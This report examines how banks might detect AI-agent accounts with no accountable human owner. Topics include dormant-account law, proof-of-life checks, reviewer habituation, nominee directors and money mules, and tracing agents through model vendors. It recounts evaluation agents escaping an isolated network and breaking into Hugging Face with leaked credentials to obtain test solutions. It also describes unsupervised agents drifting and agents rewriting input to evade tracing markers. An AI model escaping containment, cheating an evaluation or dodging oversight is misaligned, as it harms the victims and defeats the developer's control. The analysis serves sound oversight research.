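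The tax arrangement also separates benefit from control. The developer receives money from an agent she may be unable to stop, so the account can pass the benefit test without having an accountable principal. Qu and colleagues expect the second and third arrangements to appear first because they pay the developer. If they are right, most early self-sovereign agents will have a human beneficiary, and the benefit test will miss them. The bank could at least look for the person receiving the payments.

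The test fails for the consultant as well, because he still owns the fund that receives the surplus. The bank would also have to check whether anybody ever spends money from the fund. If the fund only grows, the consultant gains only on paper, as he would even if he were dead.

The test would also flag some lawful accounts. A charity has no owner to pay, a start-up reinvests its income, and a parent may leave a child's savings alone for eighteen years. An owner may also live on a salary from elsewhere, or draw the profits through an account at another bank. If 20% of profitable lawful business accounts pay nothing to an owner in a given year, compared with 50% of profitable business accounts run by ownerless agents, the likelihood ratio is only 2.5. Both percentages are guesses, but the test would need to separate the two groups much better than this to justify doing more than asking a question.

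### When the owner dies

Hu and Fangting compare agents that outlive their owners to feral animals, domesticated creatures that have returned to the wild with their abilities intact. They say an agent on a blockchain cannot die but can go bankrupt, and that anyone who tops up its wallet decades later will revive it. They expect its behaviour to drift once nobody is there to notice and correct it. Their real-world evidence is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold wallets, issue crypto tokens to fund themselves and produce successors. The agents' behaviour diverged after exposure to social media. If drift is common, the log of an abandoned account may change gradually, with nothing to mark the day the owner leaves. This would be hard to recognise, because lawful businesses also change over the years.

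Banks can also lawfully continue making payments after a customer dies. According to the New York State Senate's *Death or Incompetence of Customer*, part of the state's commercial code, a customer's death does not end a bank's authority to pay until the bank knows of the death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act. Somebody therefore has to tell the bank, but an agent's owner may have been the only person who knew the agent existed.

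Laws on dormant accounts may not provide a backstop, because they mostly deal with inactive accounts that their owners have forgotten. In Britain, *Transfer of balances in dormant accounts* defines an account as dormant after 15 years without a transaction by the holder or on the holder's instructions. An agent that trades every night on instructions the holder gave before dying might keep the account from ever meeting this definition.

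American states disagree about whether automatic activity counts as a sign of the owner's interest. Illinois, as noted, ignores recurring payments. Wisconsin counts deposits and withdrawals that the owner authorised earlier, according to Justia's *2023 Wisconsin Statutes & Annotations* (2023). California made a similar choice for cryptocurrency in a 2025 law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 822* (2025). Companies holding such assets must eventually transfer them to the state if the owner has been out of touch for three years, but a recurring transaction that the owner once authorised counts as an act of ownership. This protects someone who buys bitcoin through a monthly plan, because the state will not take her savings while the plan is running. The Illinois rule is the better model, however, for a bank looking for ownerless agents.

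Even the Illinois rule has a gap. The statute behind it, the Illinois General Assembly's *Indication of apparent owner interest in property*, presumes that an owner's agent or representative acts on the owner's behalf. The legislators probably had lawyers and relatives in mind, but if a court extended "agent" to software, an AI agent's activity could keep a dead owner's account from being treated as abandoned.

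Hu and Fangting's fictional technical standard, dated 2035, requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Once the owner's death is proven, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody claims it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent goes to a common pool.

Hu and Fangting also identify dangers in their own design. A thief could forge proof that a living owner had died and take over her agents. Someone who profits from an agent could hide its owner's death. Most seriously, transferring a valuable agent when its owner dies gives the heir a motive for murder. In response, they require several independent witnesses, delay the transfer and let the supposedly dead owner object. A bank could adopt the simplest part of the design by asking each customer who registers an agent to name someone to take it over. The named person might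 refuse, which Hu and Fangting list as an open problem, but the bank would still have someone to contact.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another work of speculative design, describes an "agentic will" that a person signs. After witnesses confirm the person's death, the will starts an AI agent that acts as executor. The bank would have a genuine, signed record of what the customer wanted, but no living person would be accountable for the result.

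### What pension funds know about silence

Pension funds have long dealt with concealed deaths, because relatives may keep collecting a pension if nobody reports that the pensioner has died. Many funds therefore require yearly proof of life from pensioners abroad. *Lutte contre la fraude* (2025), a briefing by France's state pension insurer, L'Assurance retraite, reports that about 500,000 people must supply it. The insurer can skip this step for roughly half of its pensioners abroad because their countries automatically report deaths to France.

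In 2024 the French consulate in Algiers summoned 1,552 pensioners aged 88 or over and found that 225 of them (about 14%) had died, 156 before the summons. Document checks had found undeclared deaths among 2% to 5% of pensioners sampled in Algeria, according to national audit figures relayed by a French member of parliament (Dutremble, in *Lutte contre la fraude aux retraites versées à l'étranger*). Meeting pensioners in person seems to detect more deaths than checking documents, but the groups were not comparable. More than one in ten people aged 88 or over die each year, so some of the 156 may have died only recently, without anyone trying to hide it.

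Failure to appear is a much weaker sign than a confirmed death. *Amendement n° 1264* (Bernhardt, Allisio and colleagues, 2025), which proposes stricter checks, cites the auditors' finding that 27% of the over-90s summoned in Algeria never came. Some had surely died, but getting to a consulate is hard for people that age.

The United Nations staff pension fund provides a rough measure of how often living people fail to answer. *Have you returned your 2025 Certificate of Entitlement to the Fund?* (UNJSPF, 2025) reports that 8,603 people had not sent their proof of life by 30 October, two months before the deadline. The fund also reports that more than 44,000 people, close to 60% of those eligible, used the digital version that year. This suggests that about 73,000 people were eligible and around 12% had yet to respond, most of them presumably alive but slow to respond.

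An earlier example assumed that only 2% of accountable customers would fail to answer a bank, which gave a likelihood ratio of 40. At 12%, the ratio falls to about 7, and only one in 150 of the customers who stay silent is unaccountable. A bank's rate might be lower than the fund's, because pensioners are older than most bank customers and the fund's deadline had not yet passed. But the pensioners also risked losing their income, which is a stronger incentive to reply than most bank letters give.

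The fund then sent a second form, searched for the missing people with the help of retiree associations and accepted late proofs until 15 May 2026, according to UNJSPF's *Did you submit your Certificate of Entitlement (CE) for 2025?* (2026). A bank would have to take the same steps. The fund would not suspend payments until June, more than seven months after the October reminder.

### Asking the owner to do something

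A bank does not have to wait for an owner to act, because it can ask for a response and see who gives it. The usual ways of doing this differ in what they show and what they cost:

| Test | What a response shows | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh confirmation in an app | Somebody or something has the customer's device or credentials | An agent that controls the phone or inbox | Very low per customer, but some will forget or be unable to use the app |
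| Call to the number on file | Somebody answers and can, or cannot, explain the account | A synthetic voice or a hired person | Staff time |
| Meeting in person | A living person matches the file | A person who has only lent her name | Travel, and exclusion of frail or distant customers |
| Temporary hold on payments | Somebody notices and can resolve the problem | An agent that writes to complain | Unpaid wages, late fees and lost trade |

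A confirmation is easy enough to repeat, so the bank has to decide how often to request one. If it asks once a year and owners are equally likely to die or leave on any day, an abandoned agent will run for an average of six months before the next request, plus whatever time the bank allows for a reply. Monthly requests would cut the average wait for the next request to about two weeks. They would also give honest customers twelve times as many requests to miss, and customers who confirm something every month may stop reading what they confirm.

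The bank learns more from a call if it asks about the account's activity as well as the caller's date of birth. The manufacturer's treasurer can explain why last week's cloud bill doubled, but someone who only has the right phone may not be able to. A person with an AI assistant listening in could probably still give a plausible answer.

None of these four tests directly checks whether the person can stop the software, which is one of the conditions for an accountable principal. The bank could check this by phoning the customer, asking them to suspend the agent for an hour that the bank picks, and watching whether the payments stop. It should not send the request by email, because an agent that reads the inbox could pause itself. An hour's pause would do almost no harm to the consultant's subscription business. The manufacturer could choose a quiet afternoon for the test, and would also find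 out whether its off switch works. A successful test would not show that the customer has anything to lose, since an employee or a hired engineer might also be able to stop the agent.

A temporary hold is the harshest test and in some ways the most informative, because anyone who depends on the money has a reason to come forward. The bank has to consider who does. If the treasurer calls within the hour, proves her identity and explains the blocked payment, the bank knows that a human still controls the account. It would learn very little from a polite email sent from the consultant's address, and a complaint from one of his subscribers would show only that the agent has customers.

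Holds can also do lasting damage. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), describes a case in which a pension insurer found signs of a large fraud and in early 2011 suspended every pension in the affected group until the recipients came forward. One widow had missed summonses to the consulate. In March 2023, twelve years later, the ombudsman's office was still asking the insurer to reopen her case and had enclosed a certificate that she was alive. The UNJSPF explains that a recipient of a suspended UN pension gets her monthly payments back in the next scheduled payroll after the fund completes the reinstatement. A bank that uses holds needs a similar way to restore access. It can also reduce the harm by blocking only new payees and letting wages and rent go through.

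### Owners who approve everything

The manufacturer's treasurer would pass all of these tests. But suppose her software now prompts her to approve 200 payments a day, and she taps "yes" to each without reading it. The bank would find an accountable principal, although the software is in effect making the decisions.

The best evidence that this happens comes from programming, where people also approve what AI agents propose to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but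 only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most requests with an automatic check that it sells as part of the product. The testers were also working on a made-up project, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A treasurer handling her employer's money may be more careful, but the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the decline within a session, since the setting was the same at the start.

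In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a slower change in real work when they followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Written comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

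The agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They think habit is the likelier explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but better code would also need fewer comments. And a reviewer who approves 37% of what she sees still does not approve most of it.

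Some evidence also suggests that people can supervise an agent without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Similarly, a treasurer who sets firm limits and reviews only exceptions may supervise her software better than one who approves every invoice.

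Checks for a missing principal do not detect this danger because they measure whether somebody is there and able to act, and an inattentive owner is both. Checks that look for inactivity can even favour her, because her 200 approvals a day leave more traces than almost any other customer's activity, while the treasurer who set good limits and left them alone may look absent. Reid and colleagues call the underlying problem "oversight saturation". Reviewers come to trust the output, tire of repeated requests and may eventually lose the skill to judge the output. This can happen long before anything visibly fails.

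A company can test its own reviewers as Anthropic did, by slipping false invoices into the queue. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of them and an inattentive one catches 13.6%, as the testers did. The inattentive reviewer is then 4.3 times as likely to miss one invoice and about 80 times as likely to miss three in a row, if each invoice is an independent test. A bank cannot put false invoices into a customer's system, but it can ask whether the customer runs this test and what the result was.

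A bank can also ask account owners to make fewer but more informative decisions. Anthropic's users rejected only 3% of requests to approve single actions, but 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. Plans may simply contain more to object to. Still, a bank checking for human control would probably learn more by asking a company's treasurer to set her software's spending limits once a quarter, with no figures filled in beforehand, than by asking her to approve another 200 actions a day.

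## Recognising people who only lend their names

A customer who answers the bank's call, comes to the branch and pauses the software on request may still be a front. A front lends a name or an account to a controller the bank cannot see. Criminals have hired fronts for decades, and court records show what some of them knew, earned and could have stopped. The known employers were human, but an ownerless agent with money could also hire a front.

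### A director of 384 companies

Singapore requires every company to have a director who lives there, so foreign founders often pay a local resident to serve as one. That director must still supervise the company. The High Court of Singapore's *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2025) describes how Zheng, an accountant, set up or became a director of 384 companies, mostly for foreign clients who paid roughly S$1,000 to S$1,400 a year, and supervised none of them. When he could no longer handle so many companies, he recruited Er Beng Hwa, who was unemployed, at S$50 a year per company. Er became a director of 186 companies, and Zheng told him that he did not need to run them or check their transactions.

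In 2020 fraudsters moved stolen money through some of these companies. Ocean Wave, where Zheng was a director, received US$64,630 from a deceived American firm, and the money was sent to China the next day. Rui Qi, where Er was a director, received more than US$2 million stolen from three other victims. Neither man had met the client behind his company or knew what business the company did. Er was fined S$4,000. A lower court had fined Zheng too, but the High Court sent him to prison for ten months.

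Ocean Wave had two directors on file, Zheng and his client, Zhong Haibo, who owned all the shares. Zheng was a qualified professional who lived in Singapore, so a bank could easily have met him, but he couldn't have told it anything about the company. Zhong may have run the company or been a front himself, and Zheng had done almost nothing to find out which.

The judges distinguished a director who is involved in a company and makes a careless mistake from one whose business is to ignore what the company does. Their sentencing factors would also be useful to a bank. They include how far the director investigated the client, whether he monitored the company's transactions, and whether the neglect was a single lapse or a pattern.

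The Singapore Police Force's *Former Directors Of Corporate Service Provider Jailed For Companies Act Offences* (2025) describes another Singapore firm, whose two operators advertised online for people who wanted easy income. They installed two recruits as directors of 109 companies and deliberately told them nothing about the businesses. Sixteen of the companies received more than US$14.6 million from fraud victims in several countries. The other 93 may have been used for fraud that went undetected, or may have belonged to honest foreigners who only needed a local director. A nominee is therefore a reason to look for the client behind her, and some of those clients will be accountable principals.

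Sometimes the search leads to a shadow director, who runs a company without appearing on its papers, but it would find nobody behind an ownerless agent. Singapore Police Force's *Shadow Director Jailed For Money Laundering And Companies Act Offences* (2025) reports a 24-month sentence for one shadow director, Han Yufei.

### Accounts that carry other people's money

A money mule lets someone else move money through her account, for a fee or because she has been tricked. She usually has the login and could block a payment, whereas a nominee director may have no access to the company's bank account.

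A company account can serve the same purpose. In August 2022, police in Singapore learned that US$210,102.74 from an overseas investment scam had reached SIMCW Tech's account. Singapore Police Force's *Company And Director Sentenced For Money Laundering Offences* (2026) reports that the company could not explain the money satisfactorily. Its sole director, Sim, did not supervise either of his two companies or know what was passing through their accounts. The police attributed the company's offence to his neglect.

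A bank could have identified Sim and telephoned him. He probably could not have answered a question about the latest large payment, although a mule coached by fraudsters might. The account's transactions are harder to explain away. A mule's account typically receives money from strangers and quickly sends it on, as Ocean Wave's did. Solicitors, letting agents and payroll firms do this too, but they can show the bank a contract with the people whose money it is.

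### Ninety laptops in Arizona

IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes a woman who acted as a front in dealings with both employers and banks. North Korean IT workers got remote jobs at American companies by posing as US citizens and residents. The companies sent work laptops to Christina Chapman's home in Arizona, where she kept them so that the work appeared to come from inside the country. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops there in October 2023, and she had shipped another 49 devices abroad. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, defrauded 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

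Each employer thought it was dealing with one employee, but three people were involved. The person whose name was on the contract knew nothing about the job. Chapman had the laptop but did not do the work, and the worker was beyond the employer's legal reach. A check on any one of them could have confirmed that a human was present.

Chapman was also a money mule. Some of the workers' wages went straight into her accounts, and she sent the proceeds overseas. The court ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged the North Koreans for her help (Fortune, 2025). That is about 1% of the $17.1 million the workers earned (Gerut, 2025). A bank that looked only at deposits might have taken her for the beneficiary, so banks also have to look at how much money stays in the account.

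Gerut reports that Chapman, who had pleaded guilty, claimed to have helped unwittingly. Notes in her house matched each laptop to a company and an identity, so whatever she knew about the workers, she could have answered detailed questions about the equipment. A bank should therefore ask about the business and where its money goes.

### Owners who do not exist

The workers used the identities of 68 real people, and the scheme reported false income to the tax authorities under some of those names. A victim may notice this and complain, so the fraud is easier to sustain with an invented owner. Such an owner often has a synthetic identity, which combines genuine details, such as someone's identification number, with false ones. An applicant can support either a stolen or an invented identity with a deepfake, which is a generated or altered face or voice.

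Official figures give a bank little idea of how many applicants are synthetic. The US Treasury's FinCEN found that about 1.6 million of the suspicious activity reports that firms filed in 2021, or 42%, related to identity. These cases were suspected rather than confirmed, and covered far more than invented people. In November 2024 FinCEN warned that reports of suspected deepfakes had been increasing since 2023, but did not say how many there were. A bank would need the number of false applicants per thousand applications to estimate how often its checks fail, and neither publication provides it.

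Meeting customers in person would expose invented owners, but it also gives whoever is behind the account a reason to hire a real person.

### When software does the hiring

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook considers what happens when the employer is an AI agent. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent organises a pyramid scheme that the user never wanted. It hires people online to set up a company, arrange its financing and organise meetings, and each person sees only an ordinary job.

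Under English law, someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is an "innocent agent", and the person who used her is responsible as if he had done it himself. Krook cites a case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, unaware, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. The principle depends on finding someone further up the chain with a guilty mind. If the AI devised the crime itself, there may be no such person, and the law cannot convict the AI.

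Krook considers whether the user, the AI, its developer and the hired worker would be liable in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for a user who orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. Counting all nine overstates the gap in liability, because five of them concern the AI itself, which current law cannot hold liable in any scenario. The hired worker could be liable in all five scenarios if she knew enough.

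In the scenario closest to an ownerless account, nobody can identify the user, and the worker is the only human the police can find. Krook expects the police to have a strong incentive to hold her responsible.

Something similar happened in New Zealand without any AI. *Lu Zhang v Ministry of Economic Development* (High Court of New Zealand, 2011) concerns an office manager whose employer set up companies to sell to overseas buyers and named her as the local director. She signed the forms for 74 of them. One later leased a cargo plane that was found carrying 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons. Zhang knew nothing about it, but she was the only person prosecuted over events connected to the flight. Her offence was giving her work address on forms that asked for her home address, and the court convicted her without further penalty.

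The authorities easily identified Zhang and brought her to court. She could be held responsible for the paperwork, but she had no influence over the plane, and the judge was certain that the weapons would have travelled whichever address she gave.

Krook wants hired workers to answer for their actions more often. He proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, for risks that are common knowledge. He also expects courts to develop a duty to take care when an AI gives suspicious orders, such as an order to accept a huge transfer. Such rules would encourage people to ask questions before lending their names, but would not give them any control over the account. A bank would still have to check separately whether the named person controls it.

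RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, launched in February 2026. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings public on 20 February. Clients had posted 99 of them through interfaces meant for software. People can also use those interfaces, and agents can use the ordinary website, so this does not establish that 99 listings came from autonomous agents. The platform labelled the client as human in 300 of the 303 listings, so workers could not reliably tell who or what was employing them.

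Some listings would concern a bank directly. One offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Others offered a few dollars in cryptocurrency to people who registered with an exchange and completed its identity check. Mehta and Deshkumar saw the offers but not the results, and workers had filled only a small share of the places offered on the site.

They also wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings with one false alarm. That error rate is probably optimistic, because they tested the rules on the listings they had already studied. The rules examine one listing at a time, so they could miss a crime divided into harmless-looking jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters need to check for such combinations of jobs, and cautions against generalising from the early RentAHuman findings until researchers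 replicate them on other platforms and at other times.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) gives a later count from the same site. Of 779 task listings collected on 31 May, 72 had a client labelled as an agent or bot, but these came from only 20 displayed names. Two rival sites had one listing between them. About 31% of the 779 asked workers for some proof of identity, so a worker may see nothing unusual when a client who intends to misuse her identity asks for it. YeckehZaare notes that the labels cannot show who designed, supervised or benefited from a task. The evidence shows that people will apply for such work, but not how often an agent without a human principal has hired anyone.

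### Proof of being a person

Personhood credentials were proposed mainly to stop one person or program from posing as thousands of invented people. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in a 2024 paper, *Personhood Credentials*. A trusted issuer, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person and give her one digital credential. She could then prove to a website that she holds a credential without revealing her name. Each website would see a different pseudonym, as in the proposed agent registry.

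The best-known system of this kind is World ID, which gives a credential to people who let a device called an Orb scan their irises. The project said in spring 2025 that it had verified about 12 million people. In 2024, regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting scans because of privacy concerns. Governments could issue similar proofs through digital identity wallets, which EU countries were due to offer by the end of 2026.

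A credential could stop an agent from opening an account for an owner it had invented. It could also stop one person from opening many accounts at the same bank under different names, but not from opening one account at each of many banks.

Zheng, Er, Sim and Chapman could have obtained genuine credentials, because each is a unique living person. The issuer does not check whether the holder controls a particular account or would bear its losses. Suppose that of 100 unaccountable accounts, 40 have invented owners and 60 are in the names of real people who have lent them. A credential requirement would block the 40. If the operators of half of those then found real people to act as owners, 80 accounts would remain, and all of them would have a verified human on file.

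The incentive to fabricate an owner, which Hu and Fangting identified, also grows as a verified identity entitles its holder to do more. If banks, shops and employers all accepted the same credential, a borrowed one would be worth more too.

### Questions for the person on file

Five questions help to separate a principal from a front. A bank cannot rely on any one of them, because some fronts would pass it and some honest customers would fail:

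| Question | A front who could pass | An honest customer who could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does she know the business? | A nominee whom the controller has briefed | A widow who inherited a firm and leaves it to the manager |
| Does she receive the gains? | A mule who keeps a large cut | A charity's treasurer, or a manager on a salary |
| Can she stop the activity? | A mule with full access to the account | A partner in a firm where every instruction needs two signatures |
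| Is she behind only a few firms, or firms that belong together? | Someone lending her name for the first time | A professional director or an insolvency practitioner |
| Could she bear a loss? | A prosperous accountant | A student with a first business and no savings |

**Knowledge.** Er could not have told a bank what Rui Qi sold or who its customers were. The widow may not know why last week's payment went out, but she can name the manager who does and can dismiss him. The bank should therefore let a customer refer its questions to someone else, then check that this person exists, understands the business and answers to the customer.

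**Gains.** A front often receives a fee that depends little on how much money passes through. Er would have received the same S$50 if Rui Qi had received nothing. An honest manager may also have a fixed salary, so the bank has to ask who gets the rest of the money. The charity's treasurer can point to accounts showing what the charity spent on its work, while Er knew nothing about where Rui Qi's money went.

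**Power to stop.** Er was legally a director, but the client, Hou Xiaohui, was the only person authorised to sign for Rui Qi's bank accounts, so Er could not have cancelled a payment himself. Chapman could have unplugged the laptops at any time, and most mules could block their own accounts. Lacking the power to stop the activity is therefore a useful sign that someone is a nominee, but having that power is only weak evidence that someone is not a mule. If a firm requires two signatures, the bank can ask both partners to give the instruction together.

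**Whether someone is a director of many unrelated firms** is the easiest question to check from records, at least where company registers are public. Zhang was a director of 74 companies, Er of 186 and Zheng of up to 384. The Star's *Jail, fine for man who registered shell companies* (2026) reports that Singapore prosecuted nine nominee directors in 2023, one of whom had 980 companies, through which more than S$5 million in criminal money had passed.

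Suppose a bank has 10,000 company accounts, 10 of them unaccountable. Assume that 20% of the unaccountable accounts and 0.5% of the others have a director who also directs more than 50 unrelated firms, which gives a likelihood ratio of 40. If the bank flags every account with such a director, it flags about 52, of which 2 are unaccountable. It misses the other 8, whose directors have lent their names to only a few firms.

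Counting only unrelated companies keeps some honest customers off the list. A property developer may have a separate company for every building, but those companies share an owner and a purpose. Professional directors and insolvency practitioners, however, work for unrelated firms, so the bank should ask what they do for the firm in question. A professional title is not enough to clear someone, since Zheng was a chartered accountant. Singapore Police Force's *Former Director Of Former Corporate Service Provider Sentenced* (2026) concerns a company that provided secretarial services to firms belonging to two men later convicted of money laundering.

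**Means to bear a loss.** It is better for a bank to compare the money moving through the account with what the person on file has at stake than to ask only how wealthy the customer is. A wealth test would turn away poor people and accept Zheng. A student who puts $2,000 of her own into a business with $5,000 in sales will feel its losses immediately. By October 2020 Er was earning S$1,400 a month from Zheng's firm, and his pay did not depend on whether Rui Qi made or lost money. His fine was well under 1% of what the victims had lost.

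## Finding an owner nobody has declared

The police in Singapore had a director's name to start from when they traced stolen money to a company. Sometimes an observer has only the activity itself, or the name of someone uninvolved. The agent may then have no principal, or one the observer cannot see. In July 2026, a company that had just expelled an AI agent from its servers could not identify the agent's owner, which turned out to be one of the world's best-known AI developers.

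### The intruder at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. Staff used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They did not know which model powered the agent, or even whether it was a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or a model anyone can download. They reported the attack to law enforcement and named no suspect.

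The agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym in an isolated network, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in to get them. OpenAI had not asked for this and did not know about it.

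It had seen parts of the problem. On 27 June a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were behaving strangely, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July staff shut down an internal server after finding that agents had taken it over. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

After reading about the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact a day earlier, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 19 July another alert showed OpenAI that agents were attacking its own servers, but nothing yet linked them to Hugging Face.

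The two companies made the link on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an account at an outside storage service, where the agents had kept files, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack.

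Hugging Face could see what the agent did but not who ran it. OpenAI could look up which test an agent belonged to but did not know it had a reason to. Luck also helped, because the alert of 19 July concerned a separate episode that had played no part in the break-in. Without that alert, OpenAI might have remained a concerned customer for much longer, unaware that the agent was its own.

The agents used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed on the internet, including 14 that one agent found in a single public dataset. The names on those accounts would have misled anyone looking for the agents' owner, because the registered holders' only involvement was exposing their credentials.

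OpenAI easily meets most of the conditions for an accountable principal. Everyone knows who it is, American courts have jurisdiction over it, and it stopped the tests once it understood what had happened. Whether it will bear the consequences is less certain. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why nobody is charging the company under the main American law against hacking. In practice, OpenAI failed the condition of control. For about eleven days it could have stopped the agents but did not know that it needed to, so its ability to stop them did not help the victim.

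### No principal, or none in view

Whether an account counts as unaccountable depends partly on who has looked for a principal and how hard, but a failed search doesn't make an agent ownerless. On 16 July, nobody at Hugging Face could name a principal for the intruder, although it had an owner the whole time.

How much a failed search should count depends on how often such a search succeeds when there is somebody to find. Call this chance *d*. A search for the principal of an ownerless agent always fails, so

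likelihood ratio of a failed search = 1 / (1 − *d*).

Suppose one agent in 1,000 is ownerless. If a search would find 20% of existing principals, it is 1.25 times as likely to find nothing for an ownerless agent as for an owned one, and one in 800 of the agents without a known principal is ownerless. If it would find 90%, the ratio is 10 and the share is one in 101. A search that finds 99% still leaves about ten owned agents without a known principal for every ownerless one.

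An investigator who runs several searches can multiply their ratios only if the searches fail independently, which they probably do not. An owner who uses a false name at the bank is likely to use one at the cloud company too. The formula also requires that no search leads to the wrong person, such as the holder of a leaked password.

So a failed search is weak evidence that an agent has no principal, because the search may have missed one. Proving that a principal exists is easier, since it only requires finding one, and there may be a way to do that for an agent that uses a commercial model.

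### A marker for the model company to find

Most capable agents rely on a model run by a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which records each request against a customer's account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect those records with what a victim sees, and cites the Hugging Face case as an example of the gap between the two.

Their protocol has four steps. Imagine that a bank suspects nobody is behind an account whose messages seem to come from an agent.

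1. **Planting.** An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it. If the agent answers messages, the body can simply write to it. If not, the body has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the content there, with a tripwire that records when the agent reads it.
2. **Asking.** The body notes the time and sends each vendor a description of the content, with a short period around that time.
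3. **Searching.** Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that period. The search stays inside the vendor, so the authorised body does not see unrelated customers' conversations.
4. **Answering.** The vendor ranks the sessions that match and identifies the accounts behind them. It can then warn or suspend a customer itself, or pass the result on for investigation or legal process.

The short period keeps the search manageable because the vendor only has to examine what its customers were doing around that moment, instead of all its records. Unlike an agent registry, this method doesn't require anyone to register an agent in advance.

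The simplest marker is an exact string, such as an invented reference code in a support message. This works almost perfectly if the operator doesn't interfere. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they placed in a conversation. Ordinary processing can still lose a code before it reaches the model, for instance when speech-recognition software mishears it or a browsing agent leaves it out of a page summary.

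They therefore also built markers from meaning. In a telephone call, a marker might combine the caller's mood, the topic and a habit of speech. Each feature is common, but a particular combination within a few minutes can be rare. The authorised body picks a few features at random from a long list and keeps the choice secret from the operator. The vendor runs a classifier, a program trained to recognise the features, and reports a match if a session contains enough of them.

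Chocron and colleagues tested this on web pages, computer-generated conversations and an agent solving hacking exercises. The results below are for five planted features and an operator who does not try to evade the search. The likelihood ratio is the recovery rate divided by the false-match rate.

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions recovered | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | Likelihood ratio |
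|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 64 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 27 |

The vendor could cut false matches to 2.0% by requiring all five features on web pages, but it would then recover only 86.3% of the marked pages.

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The false-match rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. In that setting and on the web, the marked texts were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to search for features and may have inflated the recovery rate. Nobody has yet tried the method on a vendor's real logs.

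An operator can also try to evade tracing by having incoming text rewritten before the model sees it. This can lower the recovery rate, slightly in some settings and severely in others, but it tends to remove details that the agent needs for its work. The owner of an abandoned agent can no longer set up such a filter, so the consultant's agent would probably be easy to trace unless he had done so before he vanished.

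### How far a match narrows the search

Suppose 10,000 sessions are active at a vendor during the period, and one of them is the agent's. At the error rates for conversations, one search would probably find the right session, but the vendor should also expect about 150 false matches. At the error rates for web pages, it should expect about 1,060 false matches. Suspending every customer matched by one search would therefore punish mostly innocent customers.

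Repeating the search with new features shortens the list. If the errors were independent, three rounds of conversation would leave about 0.03 false candidates on average (10,000 × 0.015³) and keep the right one in about 90% of cases. Three rounds with web pages would leave about 12 false candidates. The real numbers of false candidates would be higher, because a long and varied session contains many of the features by chance, so one that matches once is likely to match again.

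An exact code avoids most of this trouble when the operator is not hiding. For the consultant's agent, the authorised body could put a fresh reference number in an email and wait for the agent to read it. But the bank should not expect to run such searches itself. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised bodies, record those requests, and review the result before acting on it.

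### An account is not yet a person

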